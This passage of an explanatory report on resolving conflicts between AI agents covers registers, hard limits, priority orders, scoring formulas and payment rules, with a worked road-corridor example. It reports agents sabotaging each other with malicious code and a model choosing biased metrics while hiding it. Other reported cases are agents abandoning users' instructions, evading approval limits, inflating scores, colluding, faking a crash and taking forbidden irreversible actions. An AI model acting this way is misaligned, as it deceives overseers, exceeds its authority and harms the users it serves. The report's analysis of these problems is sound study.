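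Sinha and colleagues included such a check, a detector that raised an alert whenever a group's share of capacity changed at least four times within a set period. This happened 11 times in the 17 minutes. They labelled these episodes implicit conflicts but warned that ordinary swings in traffic could have produced them. An operator should treat repeated reversals as a reason to check who made the changes and why. This shouldn't take long if the register holds both agents' declarations.

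Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which two agents undo each other's work without sending plainly contradictory commands. A retail company has a stock agent, which must keep products available when customers order them, and a cash-flow agent, which must limit the money tied up in unsold goods.

1. The stock agent notices that a product sometimes sells out, so it orders enough to keep three months' supply in reserve.
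2. The cash-flow agent sees money tied up in slow-moving stock and starts delaying purchase orders.
3. The stock agent detects the delays and marks every order as critical to get it processed immediately.
4. The cash-flow agent responds by requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999, which need no approval.

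The company loses its bulk discounts. It runs out of some products when the delays succeed and has too much of others when the urgent orders get through. Its profits collapse, although both agents technically meet their targets.

The company could have caught this at several points. A list of settings would have shown from the start that both agents control purchase orders. By the third step, a log would have shown one agent repeatedly delaying what the other had ordered. It would also have shown that every order was labeled "critical", which makes the label useless. The split orders are harder to catch because each one is within the rules. Someone would have to add up the purchases by product or supplier to see that the stock agent was avoiding the approval limit. By that stage the conflict had also disabled a human check that the company may have relied on for other purposes, such as preventing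 fraud.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The retail case is fiction, but *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment on what agents do when nobody has looked for a conflict. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the experiment to follow up on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

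All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged one another's with increasingly aggressive malicious code. Their instructions did not call for this, and each was trying to finish an ordinary job.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, locking the others out. Others ended in passivity, when all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stop or agreed on some other arrangement. The remaining episodes never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, or about 118 of 120. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended in force or without a settlement. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

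The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent first won by force, but the agents later reversed this and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to settle peacefully doesn't simply improve as models become more capable, because a more capable agent can also take forceful action faster. An operator therefore can't assume that upgrading its agents will make conflicts harmless.

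Newer models may also avoid conflicts by avoiding shared work. In another of Anthropic's tests, up to 80 agents built a computer game together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes that they never merged into the shared code, often because the changes conflicted. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by keeping to their own files, an option that agents with separate missions on the same road don't have.

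A register would have exposed the conflict over the programming language before any agent changed anything, since its three entries would have named the same software but three different languages. It might also have reduced the hostility. In the episodes that ended well, the agents often realized that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply attacking them. An operator could test this by repeating the experiment with a register that all three agents can read. The operator could also use models from different developers, since copies of one model tend to act alike.

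### Whether a truce is good for the operator

In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions were incompatible, and asked for a person to intervene. That was about as good an outcome as an operator could hope for once the conflict had started, because only the people who gave the instructions could say which one was a mistake.

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents went further and held a contest, rewriting the software in each language and agreeing that the fastest or otherwise best-performing version would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

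The contest was better than the four hours of malicious code it ended, but nobody had asked the users whether speed mattered to them. A user might have chosen Go because the company's staff could maintain it, and a faster program in Rust would then be of little use. The losing agents had no authority to give up their users' choice of language, and the users might have found out only when they looked at the finished software.

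Mission agents could do the same with the corridor plans. If the transport agent proposed that the plan with the highest total score should win, the others might think this fair, and its favourite, P, would win. If the clean-air agent proposed judging each plan by its lowest score, that would also sound fair, and its favourite, R, would win. The choice of measure can largely determine which plan wins, and that choice belongs to the city.

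A truce in which everyone stops also has a drawback. If stopping leaves the road as it is, all three missions stay at the fallback, which is worse for each of them than any of the plans. That may be acceptable for a short time so that an official can decide. But if no official knows about the truce, the road could stay that way for months while the agents report no conflict.

An operator would sometimes want the agents to settle a conflict themselves, for example when two of them need the same signal for the next five minutes and no official could answer in time. The operator can authorise this in advance, as it can authorise bargaining under set rules. It should decide beforehand which matters the agents may settle and by what measure, and require them to record every truce in the register, including which instructions they have stopped following.

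## Setting hard limits and an order of priority

An operator can settle many conflicts before they arise by fixing a rule. The two simplest rules are hard limits and priority orders. A hard limit is a minimum that no tradeoff may breach. A priority order ranks the missions so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. A short program can apply either rule, and officials can explain both to the public. However, small choices in how the operator writes the rule can decide the outcome.

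### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out some plans but doesn't choose among the rest, so the city also has to say what it wants to maximise. It sets a minimum score mᵢ for each mission i, then picks the plan x that maximises an objective g(x), subject to sᵢ(x) ≥ mᵢ for every mission, where sᵢ(x) is the plan's score for mission i.

Suppose the city wants the highest transport score it can get, with floors of 40 for clean air and 60 for ambulances. P scores 35 for clean air, so the clean-air floor removes it. The other three plans pass both floors, and the city picks Q. If the city keeps the clean-air floor at 40 and raises only the ambulance floor, the answer changes quickly:

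| Ambulance floor | Plans that pass both floors | Plan with the best transport score |
|---:|---|---|
| 60 | Q, R, S | Q |
| 62 | R, S | R |
| 65 | S | S |

With a floor of 65, only S is left, so it no longer matters what the city wanted to maximise. Raising one floor by five points has changed the city's choice from Q to S. An official who already favoured S could get it by proposing 65, which sounds like a modest safety standard. Before adopting a floor, the city should therefore work out which plans meet each of several possible floors, and ask for a reason for the proposed number, such as medical evidence on delays.

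### Priority orders

Computer scientists call a priority order lexicographic because it ranks plans the way words are ordered in a dictionary. Plan x ranks above plan y if x scores higher on the highest-priority mission on which their scores differ.

If the city puts ambulances first, it picks S, the ambulance agent's favourite. Putting another mission first likewise gives that agent's favourite, so the order of the other two missions makes no difference. The only tie in the ambulance column is between P and Q, and both are far below S.

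The order also ignores how much the lower-priority missions lose. A fifth plan that scored 94 for ambulances and 100 for everything else would still lose to S. One remedy is to treat all scores at or above a threshold as equal, which makes ties more common. If the city sets the threshold at 60 for both ambulances and clean air, all four original plans tie on ambulances, Q and R tie on clean air, and Q wins on transport.

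It is easy to choose from a table this way but harder to train an agent to do so. Developers usually train agents on a single reward, and *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that there is generally no straightforward way to write a priority order as one. It presents methods that maximise one reward, then maximise a second without reducing the first. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods for such tasks as heuristics without guarantees, which sometimes failed to reach the goal.

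### A smart home that uses both rules

Rangila, Siriweera and colleagues (2026), in *S5-SHB Agent*, describe a smart home with an arbiter. Seven agents built on language models each look after one concern, and each has a priority: safety 1.0, health 0.9, security 0.8, privacy 0.7, energy 0.6, climate 0.5 and maintenance 0.4. Every 20 seconds they read the same sensor data and may issue commands. When agents send different commands to one device, the arbiter works through four stages:

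1. If one command comes from the safety agent, it wins.
2. Otherwise, a language model picks a winner after reading the commands, the sensor data, the residents' preferences and the priorities.
3. If the language model fails, a formula scores each agent on its past performance.
4. As a last resort, the agent with the higher priority wins.

The third stage scores each agent as 0.6 × a × (1 − 0.5c) + 0.4 × p, where a is the agent's acceptance rate, c its conflict rate and p its priority. Suppose the system has accepted everything from both the energy and climate agents, but energy has a conflict rate of 40% and climate one of 10%. Energy scores 0.72 and climate 0.77, so climate wins even though energy has the higher priority. An agent can therefore lose a conflict because it has been in many before, regardless of who caused them.

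The safety override guarantees that the safety agent wins, but it doesn't guarantee residents a minimum level of safety, because the agent's command wins even if it has misread a sensor. The system's hard limits are nine settings that no one can change, including the safety thresholds, and rules in the devices themselves that respond to smoke or gas before any language model does.

Rangila and colleagues measured only part of this. Residents have two sliders, one trading comfort against energy and the other security against privacy. Their tests confirmed that the sliders change the priorities of those four agents and no others. But the priority of security can rise to 1.0, so a resident worried about burglars can put security above health, perhaps without realising it.

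The system accepted all 3,916 of the agents' decisions in ten simulated sessions, but this doesn't show that the decisions were good. Rangila and colleagues report that the arbiter resolved every conflict, but they don't say how many conflicts there were or which stage settled each one. A procedure that ends in a fixed ranking will nearly always produce a winner. No one has tested whether it picks the right one, or how the whole system performs outside a simulator.

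### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

Agents may not reliably follow limits and rankings that are only written into their instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested how well models follow such rankings, using 853 tasks with up to 12 numbered levels of priority. In the coding tasks, one instruction might require tabs and a higher-ranked one spaces. A model passed a task only if it followed every instruction that wasn't overridden by a higher-ranked one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. Accuracy fell as the researchers added levels and conflicts, even though the number of instructions the model had to follow stayed the same.

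These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But models also have trouble with short rankings. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models, and none followed a two-level ranking in at least 95% of usable replies.

A ranking in a prompt can also override a limit that the ranking's author never had in mind. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave agents a user's saved preferences and a developer's written procedures that contradicted them. In some cases, the procedure required an irreversible action that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, took the forbidden action 28% of the time. Pandey then added an instruction that the procedures take "absolute and total precedence", without mentioning safety or permissions, and the figure rose to 90%.

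Some agents understand a limit and break it anyway to improve a performance figure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) sets out to measure this behaviour. The operator should therefore enforce a hard limit with a program that blocks any command that would break it. The operator can also state the limit in the agent's instructions, so that the agent doesn't waste time on plans the program will block.

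### An operator that sets no order still has one

If two agents request the same thing and nobody has ranked them, who gets it often depends on the order in which a program handles the requests. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, using simple scripted agents on a grid where two agents can't occupy the same square.

One experiment compared five rules in eight situations with six agents each, trying all 720 possible orders of the requests, for 28,800 trials in total. Under the rule that granted requests one at a time, a contest for one square could end in four different arrangements, depending only on the order. The other four rules gave the same result in every order, as long as any random tickets or rotating places stayed fixed.

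In a longer test, the six agents had 24 steps to get through a doorway. Chen and colleagues counted the agents that reached their goals and those that failed to move at least eight times in a row:

| Rule when several agents want one square | Reached the goal | Waited a long time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse all of them | 31.25% | 68.75% |
| Grant requests one at a time | 89.58% | 4.17% |
| Fixed ranking | 91.67% | 7.64% |
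| Random tickets | 90.28% | 6.94% |
| Rotating ranking | 88.89% | 8.33% |

Refusing everyone treats the agents equally but leaves most of them stuck. In a second task, where four agents had to visit a shared central square, none finished under that rule, but all finished under the others. The four rules that picked a winner performed about equally well in the doorway task, so an operator can choose among them based on fairness. Random tickets or a rotating ranking at least avoid favouring the same agent every time.

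The study provides little evidence about language models. In the usable records from 30 earlier runs with them, no two agents made valid requests for the same square.

Chen and colleagues also found a bug in an older version of their program, which checked each request against the same starting state. When four agents asked to use something with room for fewer, the program let in too many in all 72 cases, because each request was within the limit by itself. A program that enforces a hard limit therefore has to add up the pending requests before approving any of them.

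If the arbiter is a language model, the position of the requests in its prompt can matter in much the same way. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting instructions in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. In Pandey's experiment, moving the developer's procedures closer to the task made all three models follow them more often in conflicts over facts and methods. The models rarely mentioned that they had chosen. At most 2.92% of the replies in Laddha and colleagues' study flagged a conflict or hedged, and 89% of the runs in Pandey's disclosed nothing about it.

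An operator can easily test whether the order of requests affects the arbiter's choice by submitting the same requests in reverse. If the winner changes, the arbiter had no good reason for its choice, and the case should go to a person.

### Starved missions and false urgency

A mission low in the order can lose every time. S leaves transport at 40 points, only 10 above the fallback. A city might accept that on one corridor, but if ambulances get priority on every road, buses will be slow everywhere.

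The usual protection is a review date, when the operator checks how often and by how much each mission has lost, and decides whether to keep the order. Until then, a floor can protect the lower missions. With ambulances first and a transport floor of 50, the city can't pick S, so it picks R, and the ambulance score drops sharply, from 95 to 62.

Agents may also exaggerate to gain priority. The stock agent in the retail example did this when it marked every order as critical. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with confidence reports. If an agent's reported confidence determines its influence, the agent can gain by inflating the report and displacing another agent.

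A fixed order gives agents less reason to lie. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents mostly told the truth about their preferences under random serial dictatorship, where they take turns in a random order and each gets its favourite of what is left. Lying can't help an agent under that rule. When a different rule sometimes rewarded lying, some agents misreported their preferences and got better matches at others' expense.

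Still, the operator needs a way to recognise real emergencies, which a fixed order can't provide. The operator could give each agent a quota of urgent labels, say ten a week, so that a false alarm uses up a label the agent may need later. Further urgent requests should go to a duty officer, because an ambulance agent may have more than ten real emergencies in a week. Where possible, the operator should judge urgency from a record the agent doesn't control, such as that of an emergency call.

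Agents shouldn't be able to transfer their quotas of urgent labels to each other. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents competing for computing time, with the option to buy priority. One agent reasoned that it and a second agent could use all the remaining cheap hours and leave none for the third. Agents that could trade urgent labels might shut out another agent in the same way.

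### Limits that become targets, and limits that contradict each other

A floor gives an agent no reason to exceed it. With an ambulance floor of 60, the city picked Q, which scores exactly 60. If the scores are estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low, a plan estimated to just reach the floor will fall below it about half the time. The operator can set the floor a few points above the level it needs, and raise it at a review date if the agents meet it easily.

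Two limits that are each reasonable can also rule out every option when combined. Suppose one department sets a clean-air floor of 50 and another sets an ambulance floor of 65. S fails the first, Q and R fail the second, and P fails both. Leaving the road alone also fails both, because that fallback scores 30 on everything. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) points out that people typically design an agent's limits separately and assume that some action will satisfy them all. In one of its cases, a model that was under pressure to help a user but had no permitted way to do so pretended that the system had crashed.

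Other experiments suggest that agents often fail to stop in such cases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one possible and one not. Where the impossible version contained contradictory requirements, the models handled the possible version correctly 90% of the time but declined or asked for clarification on the impossible one only 41% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 got both versions right in 68.6% of pairs, while GPT-4o did so in only 14.6%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

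Urgency seems to make this worse. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 under a rule against flying. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late and decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the signs of urgency, it refused and explained why. The paper's models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so newer agents may resist pressure better.

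Refusing is safer than breaking the rule, but it can leave the person without help. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as guides to public services in Indiana, using simulated users. When no service matched everything the user had asked for, the agent had to ask which requirement the user could relax. All seven models did worse in these cases. GPT-5.4, which handled them best, found the right services 56% of the time, compared with 73% when a match existed from the start.

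A mission agent should put a similar question to someone with the authority to answer it. The operator can name an official who may grant exceptions, much as some laws allow exemptions from limits they call absolute. In the corridor case, a program could show the official that R misses the ambulance floor by 3 points and S misses the clean-air floor by 5. The official would still have to judge which shortfall is worse. Each exception should have a written reason and an end date, and if the same exception is needed repeatedly, the operator should change the limit.

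## Settling ordinary tradeoffs by formula

Hard limits and priority orders handle the cases where one mission must not give way. In most conflicts, though, the operator would accept a small loss on one mission for a large enough gain on another. A formula settles these by turning each plan's three scores into one number. This is fast and consistent, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But different formulas favour different plans, and somebody has to supply the scores.

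### Three formulas, three winners

In the corridor example, three common formulas choose three different plans:

| Plan | Sum of scores | Product of gains over the fallback | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 195 | 10,500 | 35 |
| Q | 190 | 36,000 | 60 |
| R | 186 | 32,768 | 62 |
| S | 180 | 9,750 | 40 |
| Choice | P | Q | R |

P has a higher sum than Q because its 30 extra points for transport outweigh the 25 it loses on clean air.

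The product is named after the mathematician John Nash, who derived it in 1950 for bargains between two people. It multiplies the missions' gains over the fallback of 30, so Q scores 40 × 30 × 30 = 36,000. Because the gains are multiplied, the proportion by which each one changes matters. Moving from Q to P multiplies transport's gain by 1.75 but divides clean air's by 6, from 30 points to 5. A plan that left any mission at the fallback would score zero. The result depends on the fallback, so agents have a reason to fight over it when they bargain.

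The third formula, called maximin, picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, regardless of the other scores. It would pick a plan that scored 63 on all three missions over one that scored 62 for clean air and 100 for the other two.

An operator can adjust the sum by giving the missions different weights. If each point of clean air counts w times as much as a point of the others, P scores 160 + 35w, Q scores 130 + 60w and R scores 124 + 62w. Q overtakes P when w is above 1.2, and R overtakes Q when w is above 3. S never has the highest score, whatever the value of w. If ambulances are weighted instead, S has the highest score once they count more than about 1.43 times as much as the others.

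Every plan in the table wins under some set of weights, so an official who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose any plan. The city should fix the weights beforehand. The calculation is still useful afterwards, because it shows how closely officials need to agree. If they all put the value of clean air between 1.2 and 3, they can adopt Q without agreeing on an exact number.

Some compromises won't be chosen under any weights, though. Suppose three plans score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on two missions. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided plans beats the even one. If the fallback were zero for both missions, the even plan would win under either the product or maximin.

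### Who sets the scale

The sum assumes that a point is worth the same on every mission. Maximin assumes that levels are comparable across missions, so that a clean-air score of 35 is worse than an ambulance score of 60. The product assumes less, because it requires points of equal size within each mission but no shared unit across missions.

Suppose the city decides that it has been too generous in scoring journey times, and halves every plan's transport gain over the fallback. P's transport score drops from 100 to 65, Q's from 70 to 50, R's from 62 to 46 and S's from 40 to 35. Nothing on the road has changed, but two of the three formulas change their choice:

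| Formula | Original scores | Transport gains halved |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | P | S |
| Product | Q | Q |
| Maximin | R | Q |

Halving one mission's gains doesn't change which plan has the highest product, because it halves every plan's product. This makes multiplying gains attractive when nobody can agree how many points of clean air an ambulance point is worth. The method still involves a value judgement, because it treats doubling one mission's gain as a fair exchange for halving another's, whether the gain is a shorter commute or a patient's survival.

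An agent that sets its own scale can gain influence by stretching it. A common remedy is to give the best plan for each mission 100 and the worst 0. On the corridor scores, this gives Q the highest sum, 142.6, just ahead of R with 142.4. But the scale then depends on which plans are listed. Adding a plan that scores 40 for transport, 0 for clean air and 60 for ambulances widens the clean-air range, which shrinks the clean-air differences between the other plans. The added plan has no chance of winning, but S now wins with 172.6. An ambulance agent allowed to propose plans could add such a plan on purpose.

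It is safer to define 0 and 100 in physical terms before anyone draws up a plan. For ambulances, the two endpoints might be average response times. Engineers can measure these things, but the operator should choose the endpoints openly, because deciding how much a minute saved on an ambulance journey counts against cleaner air is a political decision.

### How a false score changes the plan

Even a well-chosen scale doesn't help if an agent misreports its scores. If the clean-air agent reports P as 10 instead of 35, P's sum falls to 170 and the city picks Q. Clean air's true score is then 60 instead of 35, so the agent gains 25 points by lying. A smaller lie would also have worked, since any reported score below 30 makes the city pick Q.

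The other two formulas are no safer:

| Formula | Agent that lies | False report | Change of plan | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Sum | Clean air | P as 10 | P to Q | 25 |
| Product | Transport | Q as 41 and R as 40 | Q to P | 30 |
| Maximin | Ambulances | Q and R as 39 | R to S | 33 |

Maximin is especially easy to exploit, because an agent can veto a plan by reporting a very low score for it.

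A better formula won't remove the incentive to misreport. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) restates the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When a rule without random choices has three or more possible winners, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless one participant dictates the result. A priority order avoids the problem because its top mission in effect dictates the result.

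The simplest protection is to have the arbiter calculate the scores itself wherever it has the data. The problem remains for estimates that only an agent can make.

### Charging an agent for what it costs the others

Economists have another way round the theorem, which is to add payments. Under the Clarke pivot charge, each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. For agent i, the charge is:

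(the best total the other missions could have without i) − (the total they get under the chosen plan)

If the agents report honestly, the city picks P. Without the transport agent, the combined totals for clean air and ambulances would be 95 for P, 120 for Q, 124 for R and 140 for S, so the city would pick S. The transport agent therefore pays 140 − 95 = 45, the amount those two missions lose when the city picks P instead of S. P would still win if either of the other agents were removed, so they pay nothing.

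The clean-air agent can still get a different plan by lying, but it now has to pay for it. Transport and ambulances together would get 160 without it, so its charge is 160 minus whatever they get under the chosen plan:

| Plan it brings about | True clean-air score | Charge | Score minus charge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| Q | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| R | 62 | 36 | 26 |
| S | 45 | 25 | 20 |

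The earlier lie, which brought about Q, would lose the agent 30 points and gain it 25, so the agent does best by telling the truth and accepting P.

This result holds for any scores. An agent's score minus its charge equals its own true score, plus the others' total under the chosen plan, minus an amount its report can't affect. So the agent does best under the plan with the highest total, counting its own score truthfully. The arbiter picks that plan if the agent reports honestly, whatever the others report. *IEMAS* (2026), a framework for routing tasks among AI agents, gives the same derivation for its payments.

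The argument relies on the arbiter adding up the scores, so it doesn't hold for the product or maximin. The arbiter also has to find the exact best plan, which is trivial with four plans but hard with thousands of possible signal timings. In simulations for *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), agents facing this type of charge couldn't gain by misreporting when the program found the best allocation, but they could when it found only an approximate one.

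The charge makes agents report honestly on whatever scale the operator has chosen, but it does not correct a bad scale. If the scale gives clean air too little weight, the plan will too.

### What a charge means to an AI agent

The theory was first developed for salaried people. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for pay rules that would lead a conglomerate's unit managers to send accurate information to its head. In *Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm*, Groves and Loeb (1979) applied the idea to decisions that divisions share, such as pricing, research and the allocation of funds. A division that wants a bigger research budget resembles the transport agent that wants P.

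*The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* compares the Groves scheme with a simpler one that gives every manager a share of the whole firm's profit. If managers don't mind effort, honesty is each manager's best choice under the Groves scheme whatever the others do, but under profit sharing it is best only if the others are honest too. If managers dislike effort, honesty generally isn't best under profit sharing even when the others are honest. AI agents needn't dislike effort, so the operator could try a form of profit sharing by rewarding each agent for the total of all three scores. But each agent would then no longer have a separate mission, which would defeat one of the reasons for splitting the missions.

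A mission agent has no salary, so a charge affects it only if the charge sets back something it pursues. The operator can arrange this in at least three ways. It can subtract charges from the agent's reward during training, deduct them from a budget of points that the agent needs for later decisions, or describe them in the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to take them into account.

The operator may not need any of them. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* points out that if managers don't care how a resource is allocated, headquarters can just ask them for the facts. Similarly, the operator could have one agent with no stake in the outcome estimate the clean-air scores and another argue for clean air. The estimating agent could still be wrong, but it would have less reason to distort its numbers.

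Budgets make the charges real, but an agent can run out of points. If each agent starts the year with 100 points, the transport agent could spend 45 on each of two decisions like the corridor and have only 10 left. The city would then largely ignore traffic for the rest of the year, although drivers and bus passengers would need as much attention as before. A limited budget also weakens the argument for honesty, which assumes that a point of budget is always worth one point of score. The last few points may be worth much more than that to an agent that has almost run out.

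The city should delete transport's 45 points. Giving them to the missions that lost out may seem fair, but it would reward lying again. If the clean-air agent received half, it could report S as 59 instead of 45. P would still win, by 195 to 194, but transport's charge would rise to 59 and the clean-air agent would collect 7 extra points. A firm might hesitate to destroy money it had collected from its managers, but a city loses nothing by deleting points.

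Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose the clean-air and ambulance agents both report S as 100 and every other plan as 0. S wins with 240. If the arbiter removes either agent from the calculation, S still wins because of the other's false report, so the arbiter charges neither. By their true values, clean air gains 10 points, ambulances gain 35, and transport loses 60. If the ambulance agent alone had told this lie, the arbiter would have charged it 50 for its gain of 35.

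The agents might not need to plan their exaggerated reports together. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, cites research in which language models setting prices for competing firms charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Copies of one model could also arrive at the same exaggeration independently. An operator can make collusion harder by keeping reports secret until all of them are in, and it can look for reports that give zero to every plan but one.

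### Tests of whether language models misreport

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models lie to rules like these, and whether charges stop them.

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens. Each agent had a private true value for the tokens and stated a value after three rounds of discussion. The tokens were split in proportion to the stated values, so an agent could get more tokens by exaggerating. The researchers counted a stated value as a lie if it was more than 10% above the true value, and they varied the penalty for misstatement across 5,400 games with six models.

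Five of the six models almost stopped lying when the penalty was so large that no lie could benefit them. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed, and it was the only one that didn't reason step by step before answering. Telling the agents that honesty was required was easier and also worked well, keeping lies below 5% across the six models. The size of the lies also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Llama mostly exaggerated a little, whereas at least three quarters of the other models' lies overstated the value by more than 200 points. If an arbiter adds up scores that have no upper limit, one such report would decide the outcome, so the arbiter should reject scores outside the 0 to 100 range.

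In one game without a penalty, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 had true values of 1 and 80. If both had stated their values honestly, the first copy would have received about one token. Instead, the second copy proposed that both state 80, and they split the tokens equally. A mission agent this accommodating would be a poor advocate, and the arbiter would rely on a false number that both sides had agreed on.

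Zaman and colleagues also found that merely telling an agent its performance measure had little effect in four other tasks. The penalty in the token game was also only text, but it entered the calculation of the agent's payoff. An operator that describes a charge in a prompt should therefore give the formula and the numbers. It should also test its agents on the actual rule, because a model's tendency to manipulate in one task barely predicted its tendency in another.

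*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested a pivot charge. Six agents each reported how likely their contribution was to be useful, and the system selected the two with the highest reports. When the agents' payoff rewarded selection, they raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. A scoring rule that penalised inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed, because a slight exaggeration near the cutoff wins the full reward for selection and incurs only a small penalty.

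In a further test, each agent had a tool that showed the expected payoff of every report it could make. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. Cancelling the benefit of selection, which removed the reason to lie, cut this to 2.1%. Adding a pivot charge as well cut it to 0.8%, but this version selected the right agents less often, 85.5% of the time against 92.5%. Both versions also need someone to check a random sample of outcomes, including for agents that weren't selected. Nobody can observe the outcome of a rejected road plan, so it would have to be simulated.

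Without such a tool, agents have to work out for themselves that honesty is in their interest. Auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid are a good test of this, because they apply a pivot charge to a single item. The winner keeps the runner-up from getting the item, so the winner pays what the runner-up was willing to pay. Bidding one's true value is always best. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with values from $0 to $49. Four older models bid below their true values, by $0.50 to $5.30 on average. They did better when the price rose in steps and they only had to decide whether to stay in. Telling them that their bid decided whether they won, not what they paid, also helped. Asking them to think about what the other bidders would do made them do worse.

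Newer models were off by only 3 cents on average. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the same rule to describe the payment as a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many cases it had correctly worked out the best bid for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. GPT-5 wasn't affected. An operator should therefore try several wordings of its charge before relying on one.

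An evaluation should check the values agents report as well as the results. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction 30 times with each of two small, older models. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value of 90 every time, but the other did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These errors were harmless because the runner-up valued the item at 65, but they could have changed the winner if the runner-up's value had been closer to 90.

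A more basic doubt is whether an AI agent has a true value to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that no system of charges can guarantee honesty if an agent's preferences change with its prompt. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping the mission's wording fixed. Contradictory preferences are harder to correct. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model that reasons well may still choose incoherently. If an agent preferred Q to P, R to Q and P to R, no set of scores could represent its preferences, and a charge would have no stable values to act on. Scores tied to physical measurements avoid some of these problems because the operator no longer asks what the agent prefers.

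### Adding up estimates of the future

Many choices affect what the city can do later, so agents have to estimate future scores as well as present ones. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies an arbiter that combines such estimates. Each agent learns by trial and error from its own reward. For every available action, it reports a Q-value, its estimate of the total reward it will eventually receive if the arbiter takes that action now. The arbiter adds up the agents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

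This gives the arbiter more information than recommendations would. If the three mission agents only named their favourites, they would name P, R and S, and the arbiter wouldn't learn that Q is acceptable to all of them. Each agent can sometimes also use a simpler model of the world. The clean-air agent, for instance, may not need to know where the ambulances are.

The estimates mislead, however, if each agent assumes that it will control the later choices. Suppose P is no longer available, and the city can either adopt Q now or build a flexible layout that leaves a choice between R and S next year. Each agent might value the flexible layout as if it would make that choice itself:

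| Option today | Transport | Clean air | Ambulances | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adopt Q | 70 | 60 | 60 | 190 |
| Flexible layout, as the agents see it | 62 | 62 | 95 | 219 |
| Flexible layout, if the arbiter then picks R | 62 | 62 | 62 | 186 |

The arbiter would choose the flexible layout for its 219 points. But the transport and clean air agents expect R while the ambulance agent expects S, and the city can't have both. Next year the arbiter would pick R because its sum is higher, and the city would get 186 points when it could have had 190.

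Russell and Zimdars traced the difference to how the agents learn. In Q-learning, an agent updates its estimate by assuming that the next action will be the best one for itself. In Sarsa, another learning method, it uses the action the arbiter actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that if every agent uses Sarsa, the arbiter's choices become the best possible for the total, whereas separate Q-learning leads to worse choices overall.

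Agents built on language models usually estimate by reasoning instead of using either of these methods, but they can make the same mistake. The operator can tell every agent how the arbiter will make later decisions and ask for estimates on that basis. It can also ask each agent what later choices it assumed. If the agents' assumptions can't all come true, the arbiter shouldn't add their estimates together. Q-decomposition also assumes that the agents report what they have learned, so it doesn't protect against exaggeration.

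### Auctions, equal budgets and mission economies

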